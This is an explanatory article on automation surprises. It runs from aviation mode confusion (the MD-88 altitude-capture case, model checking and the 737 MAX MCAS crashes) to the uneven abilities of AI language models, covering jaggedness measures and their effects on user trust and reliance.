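# Automation surprises from uneven AI capability: how unexpected failures affect trust and what helps recovery

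## What is an automation surprise, and what has it to do with uneven AI ability?

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user was counting on. Aviation researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers took over much of the flying and experienced pilots were puzzled by what their own aircraft did. The idea now applies to artificial intelligence too, because AI systems that can do very hard tasks still fail at some easy ones, and users often do not know which.

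Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to find a fault in a long piece of code, and it finds the fault in a minute. The programmer then mentions that the car needs a wash and the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The assistant recommends walking because the distance is short and walking saves fuel. The advice is fluent but useless, because the car would still be at home. It has the same tone as the answer about the code, so the programmer goes back to the code and wonders what else the assistant got wrong.

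In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car-wash question once to each of 53 models in early 2026 for Opper, a company that sells access to such models, and 42 wrongly answered "walk". On ten repeats, only five models were right every time. Opper also gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive", so some people fail this question too. But it is unlike a person to fail it moments after doing expert work.

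In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions, each with numbers that invite a calculation and a hidden reason why the plan cannot work. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Because the researchers kept the questions that models got wrong, the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. When the researchers removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it. A user who checks whether an assistant knows that a car wash needs a car will therefore learn little about whether it will apply that fact.

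Newer models do much better on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in late 2026 on 544 elementary prompts that earlier models had got wrong, grouped in sets of four close variants. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right. In 92.4% of the sets, it got all sixteen attempts right, four at each variant. Wrong answers usually came without a warning. An AI judge found that OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Failures on easy tasks have therefore become rarer but not much easier to spot, and a rare failure is more surprising because people have come to expect a correct answer.

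### From the cockpit

In 1989, Earl Wiener, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), reported the questions pilots asked about their newly automated aircraft. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA by Woods and Sarter (1998), extended his list. The extended list includes "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter take the term "automation surprise" from the standard account of the problem, a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) titled *Automation surprises*.

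A mode is a state of a system that determines what a given input does. For example, the key that normally types "a" types "A" when Caps Lock is on. Mode confusion means acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another, like someone who types a password three times without noticing the Caps Lock light. Both concepts depend on the mental model, which is the user's working idea of how a system behaves and the basis for predicting what it will do next. A driver who believes that cruise control brakes for the car ahead has a mental model that is wrong for many older cars.

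In Woods and Sarter's account, an automation surprise begins well before the crew notices it, when a pilot makes an entry that means something else in the current mode or the automation changes mode by itself in response to its sensors and internal logic. From then on, the crew's understanding of the machine's settings differs from the actual settings. The displays usually contain the information needed to spot the mismatch, but crews generally notice it only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the potential for such surprises greatest when three conditions combine: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

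An automation surprise occurs when the user discovers a mismatch that already existed. Users of AI assistants may never discover it. If an aircraft flies past its target altitude, the altimeter will show the error sooner or later, but a wrong figure in an AI-written summary may go into a report and stay there. The user is then affected by the failure without ever being surprised by it. Any study of how people react to surprises therefore covers only the failures they noticed.

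Surprise also differs from startle. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues describe surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, and startle as a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Either can occur without the other. For example, a loud bang can startle people even when they are expecting it, and a slow drift off course can surprise them without causing a startle.

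Surprise alone seems to make people perform worse. Landman and colleagues twice put 20 airline pilots through the same aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift that requires a set recovery procedure) in a moving simulator. In one run the pilots knew the stall was coming. In the other, the researchers had led them to expect a demonstration of disorientation, and asked them to look away from the displays and rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. All had practised the recovery shortly before, but they had significantly more difficulty following it when the stall was unannounced. Ratings and bodily measurements indicated that the set-up had raised mainly surprise, and startle to a lesser extent. Distraction from looking away may account for part of the effect. Landman and colleagues favour the explanation that a surprised person must work out what is going on before picking the right procedure.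 They add that automation surprises seem to be quite frequent in airline flying and mostly have no consequences.

### Two sources of surprise

Pilots and the programmer at the car wash have the same complaint, but the causes differ. The pilot does not know which mode the system is in. The active mode is a definite fact, though, and a better display or better training could bring it to the pilot's attention. The programmer is surprised by where the model's ability ends, and no indicator light warns of this because nobody, including the maker, has a complete list of the questions on which the model will fail.

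Hidden modes and uneven ability can coincide. Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers. This setting is a mode in the strict sense, because changing it can change the result for the same question. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low, the share of mathematical and algorithmic sets that it got entirely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks it fell by only about three points. A user may therefore not know which setting is active, even though it changes the limits of the model's ability on some tasks and hardly affects them on others.

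### Jaggedness

Researchers knew before chatbots that the tasks hard for machines differ from those hard for people. Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec set out in 1988, is that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the origin of the current vocabulary. In September 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues posted a paper on an experiment with management consultants, in which they described a "jagged technological frontier": AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that look about as difficult. On 25 July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed "jagged intelligence" as his own term, giving the example of a model that got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, pointed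 him to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it before.

Jaggedness here means the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks, measured against the pattern of human ability. A model that writes a working program and then miscounts the mugs in a photograph is jagged. People are uneven too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a human population as the baseline in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task they compute z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, and they cut off extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks.

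In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47, which lowers the index to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and they present the numbers only to illustrate the method. A system that is worse than people by the same margin at every task has an index of zero, as does one that is better by the same margin, so weakness alone does not make a system jagged. Users can quickly get used to a system that is uniformly weak.

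Jagged AI ability surprises people because of human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI system. The assumption mostly works among people, where someone who can prove a theorem can also count mugs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one human skill can often predict ability at similar skills, but that this does not hold for AI. People can also project from a failure. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics on social media who took the "walk" answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent. That would be a fair inference about a colleague who proposed to wash a car without bringing it, but it is a poor one about a jagged system. A brilliant proof is likewise poor evidence that such a system can count reliably.

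People also form their mental models of AI from different products. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy sees one group that bases its opinion on silly mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, and another that works with the latest models inside capable software tools. The two groups may disagree about "AI" even though each describes its own experience accurately.

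### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what is needed. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. For example, a developer who rates a coding assistant's accuracy two out of seven has low trust in it. Reliance is what the person does, such as using a system, following its advice or paying for it. The same developer still relies on the assistant if she opens it every morning.

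Surveys of programmers show that people can use AI tools without trusting them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. The daily users and the distrustful could be separate groups, but Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts total use that year at 79%. If both questions went to the same respondents, at least a quarter of them used AI tools and distrusted their accuracy. Use rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while Stack Overflow's analysis, which ADTmag also cites, found that trust in accuracy had fallen to 29% from 40% in earlier years.

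It can be reasonable to use a tool without fully trusting it. A developer can run the code to see whether it works, and a tool that is wrong fairly often may still save time when its output is quick to check. An employer may also require people to use the tool. Someone may also fully trust a navigation app but leave it off because she knows the way. People may therefore keep using a system after a failure even though their trust ratings have fallen, so steady use doesn't prove that they still trust it.

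The aim is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A user with calibrated trust might accept an assistant's algebra but recount the objects in its description of a photograph. Over-reliance means using a system where it is worse than the alternative, such as accepting its count of a crowded shelf when a glance would be more accurate. Under-reliance means not using it where it is better. A programmer who gives up AI help with debugging because of its car wash mistake would be under-relying on it, provided the assistant finds faults better than she does.

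Jaggedness makes trust harder to calibrate than it is for an ordinary unreliable machine. A single level of trust is enough for a thermometer that reads wrong one time in ten, but for a jagged system any single level is too high on some tasks and too low on others. Morris and colleagues warn mainly about too much trust, because users who see a system do some tasks very well may overestimate how well it does its weakest ones. They want makers to show people a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses so that trust can vary by task, though they concede that this information might confuse users instead.

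The programmer's second look at the code could be the start of calibrated trust or of under-reliance, or she might go on exactly as before. It doesn't by itself show that unexpected failures erode trust, as is commonly said. The outcome depends on how surprises arise, whether anyone could have seen them coming, how far a failure lowers trust in the system on tasks it does well, and whether behaviour follows belief. The practical question for the people who build these systems is whether it helps to warn users before a failure, apologise or explain after it, or change the system itself.

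## How do hidden modes surprise trained pilots?

Hidden modes surprise even experienced pilots because a control that has worked one way throughout a climb can work differently seconds later, after a change the pilot did not make. Simulators record such changes, so researchers can trace a surprise to the moment it began. One of the best-studied examples comes from a NASA study by Everett Palmer, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Palmer reported five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) analyses one of them, known as "kill the capture", in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

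### Kill the capture

The MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode (VERT SPD), it climbs at a rate the pilot sets with a wheel. In indicated airspeed mode (IAS), it climbs at whatever rate maintains a chosen airspeed. In altitude hold (ALT HLD), it stays level. A separate setting, altitude capture, must be armed for the aircraft to level off at the altitude the pilot has dialled in; otherwise it keeps climbing.

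A fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, smooths the levelling-off. The autopilot enters it without any command when the aircraft nears the selected altitude, and disarms capture at the same moment.

The crew had just broken off a landing approach and was flying level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? |
|---|---|---|
| The captain dials in 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | VERT SPD | Yes |
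| Passing 4,000 feet, he presses the IAS button | IAS | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot changes mode by itself | ALT CAP | No |
| A tenth of a second later, he turns the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | VERT SPD | No |
| Passing 5,000 feet, he presses the altitude hold button | ALT HLD | No |

As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." A voice warning repeated the word "altitude" while the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where there might have been another aircraft in real traffic.

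Four seconds earlier, the same turn of the wheel would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. In ALT CAP, it put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing left to stop the climb. The only cue was that a small window listing armed modes had changed from "ALT" to blank. Nobody can read a display and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. After that, the crew had about 15 seconds to notice the blank window.

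The captain's explanation was also wrong. Capture had armed, but the autopilot then disarmed it. A pilot who believes capture failed to arm will probably check the arming more carefully next time, which would not prevent a repeat.

### Searching for surprises by computer

Rushby wanted designers to be able to find such surprises before pilots do. His method starts with two state machines. A state machine lists the states something can be in, such as a traffic light's red, yellow and green, and the rules for which event leads from one to another. One machine describes the autopilot and the other describes a plausible mental model of it. A program then tries the possible sequences of events and reports any after which the two no longer match. Engineers routinely use this technique, called model checking, on hardware designs with tens of millions of states.

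In Rushby's mental model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model omits ALT CAP, but this need not be a flaw, since a good mental model leaves out details the user doesn't need. A pilot may even know about ALT CAP and see it as just the way the autopilot carries out a capture. The search shows whether the omission ever matters.

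Rushby needs only three variables:

- `pitch_mode`, which is `vert_speed`, `ias`, `alt_cap` or `alt_hold`
- `capture_armed`, which is true or false in the actual autopilot
- `ideal_capture`, which is true or false in the pilot's mental model

Six events can change them. Four are pilot actions: selecting IAS, vertical speed or altitude hold, and pressing the capture button, which switches capture on or off. The other two are the aircraft getting near the selected altitude and arriving at it. Rushby then states when the two machines agree. This condition is the invariant, meaning that it should hold at all times:

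`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

In words, the pilot should believe that a capture is on exactly when the autopilot is either armed for one or already flying one. Murφ, a search program from Stanford, took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz PC to find a sequence that breaks the invariant:

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
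| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false | Holds |
| Pilot arms capture | `vert_speed` | true | true | Holds |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | false | true | Fails |

This is what happened in the simulator. A shorter companion paper, *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999), shows the cause in a diagram. The pilot thinks of "capture active" as one state, but it covers two autopilot states, armed and ALT CAP. Selecting vertical speed preserves the capture in the armed state but cancels it in ALT CAP. A pilot who does not distinguish the two would find that the same action sometimes cancels the capture and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason.

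Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had examined the case by hand with Palmer, and they proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found that pressing altitude hold during the climb now disarmed capture, although capture was still armed in the mental model. He undid that part of the repair, and the program found another surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during ALT CAP, capture was cancelled in the mental model, but the aircraft kept levelling off. The autopilot and the mental model matched only after Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP.

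Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they did not report the surprise it created. Each of Rushby's versions had at most 14 reachable states. If people miss a surprise in a system this small, they will surely miss more in a real flight computer.

### What the search leaves out

A clean result from Murφ shows only that a simplified autopilot agrees with one guessed mental model, so the real system may still surprise pilots. Rushby admits he has no idea whether his rules match the real MD-88. The method also needs a manageable, finite number of states, so he replaced the exact altitude with events such as "near" and "arrived". He considers these simplifications acceptable because he aims to find faults, and a designer can check each reported fault against the real system.

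The method also provides little information about attention. Rushby simulated a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip `ideal_capture` at any moment, and he gave this pilot a light that shows whether capture is armed. With the repaired autopilot, the program found no errors as long as the pilot checked the light before every action. But the simulated pilot always looks because a rule requires it. The MD-88 had a window with the same information, and the captain still flew through his target altitude.

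Some researchers doubt that one person's mental model is the best way to explain automation surprises. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey in aviation, compared an explanation based on individual cognition with one based on sensemaking, in which people work out what is going on as events unfold and the thinking is spread across people and equipment. The survey data fitted the sensemaking explanation well. If that explanation is right, Rushby's method can still find designs that are likely to mislead pilots, but it will miss surprises that arise from how a crew works together.

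Designers could apply the method to only part of an AI system. If a coding assistant has one mode in which it asks before changing a file and another in which it changes files immediately, its maker can list these modes and check what happens if the user presses Enter just as the mode changes. But nobody has a similar list of the limits of a language model's ability. Rushby could also ignore everything the aircraft did within a mode, because the surprise came from the switch between modes. When a language model debugs a program and then recommends walking to the car wash, it may not have switched modes.

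### Three conditions for a surprise

The kill-the-capture case meets all three conditions that Woods and Sarter name: the automation acts without a command, the user's mental model has a gap, and feedback is weak. They stress the combination of the three. A lift closes its doors without a command, but this surprises almost nobody because people know that lifts do this and can see the doors move.

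Woods and Sarter call a switch like the one to ALT CAP an indirect mode change. Pilots have a reason to check the result when they press a button, but not when the mode changes without any action from them. Woods and Sarter therefore want designers to give high priority to simplifying these changes and making them fit the way pilots think.

Pilots have gaps in their mental models partly because training time is limited. Airlines taught pilots new to an aircraft a set of "basic" modes, which varied by airline, and left them to learn the rest on regular flights. One training manager told the researchers that manufacturers were building a system that needed more training time than the airline had. Manufacturers also add modes to please many customers, so pilots have to cope with some that their own airline never uses.

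Woods and Sarter distinguish between data that is available and data that people can easily interpret. The blank window was available to the captain, but a pilot has to know when to look at it and what a blank means at that point in the climb. One pilot told the researchers that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter expect little from telling crews to look harder. They would rather have displays that highlight changes and show what the automation will do next. In 1998, when they wrote, the moving map already did this for the aircraft's course over the ground, but nothing as good existed for climbs and descents.

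Pilots' own reports support the point about feedback. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined safety reports that US airline crews filed in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation surprised the crew. In 64% of these cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In 63% of the cases where the aircraft strayed from its course, air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots did. Only ten reports described an unexpected mode change that the crew caught before it affected the flight.

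Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger for the surprise in 213 cases, and in 66% of these it was the pilots' own actions. In about half of those cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, as the MD-88 crew had been. Faults in the automation or other equipment accounted for 24% of the 213. Crews decide which events to report, so these figures don't measure how common surprises are.

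### Does experience fill the gaps?

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017) gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of unexpected behaviour by automation that was working properly, and asked them why it had happened. Each pilot saw three of five scenarios, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

The easiest scenario was an aircraft that overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, which 83.1% of pilots explained acceptably. The hardest was a correctly programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions, at 21.3%. (The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but the results table lists 19 and 86 as numbers of pilots, not percentages.) An explanation could count as acceptable if it named an accurate cause without explaining how it produced the behaviour, so even these scores may overstate the pilots'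 understanding of the systems.

One scenario closely resembled the MD-88 case. As an aircraft began to capture its assigned altitude, the controller assigned a lower one, which the pilot dialled in. The autopilot was already in capture mode and did not respond to the new input, so the aircraft kept climbing and never levelled off. Of the 89 pilots who saw this scenario, 49.4% explained it acceptably and 41.6% gave no acceptable explanation at all.

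Captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot did. Experience with automated aircraft didn't help either. Yet fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew only a small or very small amount about automation. Mauro and colleagues think the complexity of the automation mattered more. Flying by hand helps pilots understand why a plane overshoots the beam, since turning too late has the same result, but it doesn't help them understand a capture mode or the hidden calculations behind a descent.

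Five scenarios are too few to establish that complexity was the cause, and pilots' answers to a questionnaire may not reflect how they would respond in a cockpit. Some pilots were also explaining aircraft types that they did not fly. Still, flight hours alone might not help, because a pilot who is surprised learns that their mental model was wrong, but often not how. The captain who said "it didn't arm", for example, drew the wrong lesson from the experience.

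### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MD-88 at least displayed its mode, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that one automatic function existed. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

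*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS originally worked. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

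On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, MCAS relied on a single sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high on this aircraft. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and alerts about airspeed and altitude followed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it with his trim switches, then handed over to the first officer without explaining that the aircraft needed constant correction. The first officer used too little trim, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds.

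Pulling the column back normally stops electric trim from pushing the nose down, but this cut-out was disabled while MCAS was operating. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues drew part of the trim system as a formal model and found the same pattern as in the MD-88. Pulling back stops nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS, so a pilot who cannot tell which system is trimming cannot predict what pulling back will do. They argue that drawing such a model during design could have exposed the conflict, although they drew theirs after the accidents, when they knew where to look.

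KNKT found nothing about MCAS in the flight crew manuals or the training. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. It took them 12 activations and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they should turn off the electric trim with two cut-out switches. They also knew nothing about MCAS, so recovery was possible without that knowledge. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and an engineer had told the captain about the aircraft's recent problems. The captain's written report left out the shaking column and the cut-out switches, so the next crew could not learn from it.

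Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly within three seconds. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, but not the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor also sets off. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. The pilots received many warnings, none of which identified the cause. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was meant to work on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

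The second accident is harder to blame entirely on missing knowledge. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. By then US regulators had told crews how to respond to a faulty sensor, and Barshi and colleagues write that this crew supposedly knew about MCAS. Flight data indicate that the pilots used the cut-out switches after MCAS activated a second time. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back. About half a minute before impact, the recorder logged two brief trim inputs, which suggests that the electric trim was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

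Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crews' actions. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. NTSB (2023) objected that they had given too little attention to human performance. For the Lion Air crash, KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor coordination in the cockpit. Barshi and colleagues point out that the confusion began when the control column started shaking, before MCAS activated. The hidden function was therefore one cause among several, though without it a faulty sensor would not have pushed the nose down.

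Boeing eventually changed both the training and the system. In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said it was updating the crew manuals. It also said MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, and would act only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overcome it by pulling on the control column, which the Lion Air crews had tried first.

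## How uneven are AI systems, and why?

AI systems are very uneven by human standards, though failures on simple questions have become much rarer. Boeing could repair MCAS because its engineers knew exactly when it switched on. Nobody knows the limits of a language model that precisely, so researchers have to test it on many tasks and compare its results with people's. Any single figure for the unevenness depends on which tasks they include.

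### Putting a number on it

The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues measures how widely a model's scores vary across tasks, in human standard deviations. The raw figures behind their two-task example show how much the result owes to the tests:

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | Score in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics contest | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
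| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics contest | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores, which gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, but it improved far more on the puzzles, so the difference shrank.

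Using different tasks can change the index as much as a new generation of model does. Suppose a tester gives Gemini 2.5 Pro nine mathematics contests and one set of puzzles, and it scores 1.99 on every contest. Its index falls from 1.50 to 0.90, about the level of Gemini 3 Pro, although the same model still does just as badly on the puzzles.

The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. The contest has 15 questions, so even a perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect score on the puzzles is 1.57 above it. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have an index of 0.47, rather than the zero one might expect. Morris and colleagues also compare the mathematics score with experts but the puzzle score with people in general. Compared with the general public, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably look better at mathematics and therefore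 more jagged.

Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to draw up a longer list of tasks. Cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning give ten to twenty categories, but a good memory score may not show whether a model can do a job. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 of them. A list based on what people use AI for would need constant revision as their habits change. The same model could get a different index from each list.

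### An experiment with consultants

Unlike test scores, the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name shows how unevenness can harm people's work, at least for one model. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported it in 2023, and a journal published it in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One kind of task was to develop and market a new product, which involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case, in which the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

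According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who used GPT-4 for the product work completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

GPT-4 made the consultants less accurate on the brand case. Of those working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. The model had processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to follow its analysis.

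For the same experiment, MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives a gain of up to 40%, an older figure than the 32% above. It also gives an average loss of 19 percentage points, which is the loss for the two GPT-4 groups combined.

These results are dated, because far better models have since replaced GPT-4. A single brand case can show that GPT-4 had a weak spot close to its strengths, but not how many such spots it had. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 questions based on business cases. GPT-4 Turbo earned 63.9% of the available credit and GPT-5.4 earned 87.2%. The share of complete answers rose from 13.2% to 47.6%, so GPT-5.4 still left something out of more than half its answers, though OpenAI has released stronger models since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating the test on each new model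 when a study finds that AI cannot do something. The brand case would need the same retest before anyone could say that leading models still fail it.

### The bridge with uneven gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why a model that performs well on average can still disappoint its users. He compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are tasks for which it knows the answer. The planks between them are its guesses from the nearest things it knows. Longer planks sag more, meaning that the guesses become less reliable as tasks get further from what the model knows.

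Suppose the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the gaps gets 5 metres. But in every 10 metres, someone crossing the bridge walks 2 metres over a short gap and 8 over a long one, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers who turn up at random wait longer for a bus than the timetable suggests, since more of them arrive during the long gaps.

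Someone who will cross only if the average gap underfoot is less than 6 metres should not cross this bridge, even though the engineer's figure makes it look safe. Gans argues that many benchmarks resemble the engineer's average because they give each area of knowledge about the same weight, regardless of how much of users' work falls within it.

His full model replaces the bridge with a line of tasks. Known points lie along it at random, with λ of them per unit of length on average. If a task x falls between known points a and b, the expected squared error of the model's best guess is:

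`σ² = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)`

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two neighboring points. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Gaps have an average length of 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, so a user can expect an error of 1/(3λ).

Gans then sets the value of an answer at 1 − σ²/q, and the value of doing without the AI at zero. The number q stands for how much error the user can tolerate. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to check, as in a first draft of a birthday speech, and low for something like a drug dose. Users who can't see where the gaps are should adopt the AI only if:

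`q ≥ 1 / (3λ)`

Users who can see the gaps do better because they can decide task by task. On the bridge, they cross the 2-metre gaps and avoid the 8-metre ones. The difference is large for someone exactly at the threshold, who gains nothing on average by using the AI for everything. Gans's formulas imply that if this person could see the gaps, they would use the AI for about six tasks in ten and get about a third of the value of an AI that never erred. This advantage shrinks as the AI improves, because there are fewer tasks to avoid.

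A maker can improve the bridge by adding pylons or by spacing the existing ones more evenly:

| Bridge | Gaps | Engineer's average | Average underfoot | Share of the walk over the longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 m and 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m | 80% |
| Twice as many pylons | 1 m and 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 80% |
| Same number, evenly spaced | 5 m and 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | All gaps are equal |

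Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap but leaves the gaps just as uneven relative to one another. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. Failures can still become less common in this model, since someone who tolerates gaps of 6 metres can now cross anywhere, though someone who tolerates only 3 still has to stay off.

The proportions also stay unchanged largely because Gans defines scaling as adding known points in the same random pattern. A company that collects its users' complaints and trains on those tasks is adding points where the gaps are longest. Gans treats this as a separate kind of investment and finds that it becomes more valuable relative to scaling as knowledge gets denser. He also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask common questions, and known points are densest around those,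 the average user gets better results than Gans's model predicts.

### Where the gaps come from

Gans does not explain why a model knows more in some areas than in others, but the training data may be one reason. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) point out that models learn largely from what people have written and made, which records the results of thinking but leaves out much of the process. A programmer who builds a chess app publishes the code, but not how she looked at the board and noticed that a position was impossible. On this view, models should be weak at skills that leave few traces, such as checking one's own work or dropping a failing plan.

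Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising three chess endgames. The models wrote good code for a board with movable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions. Newer models may well do better, as Mineault and colleagues expected.

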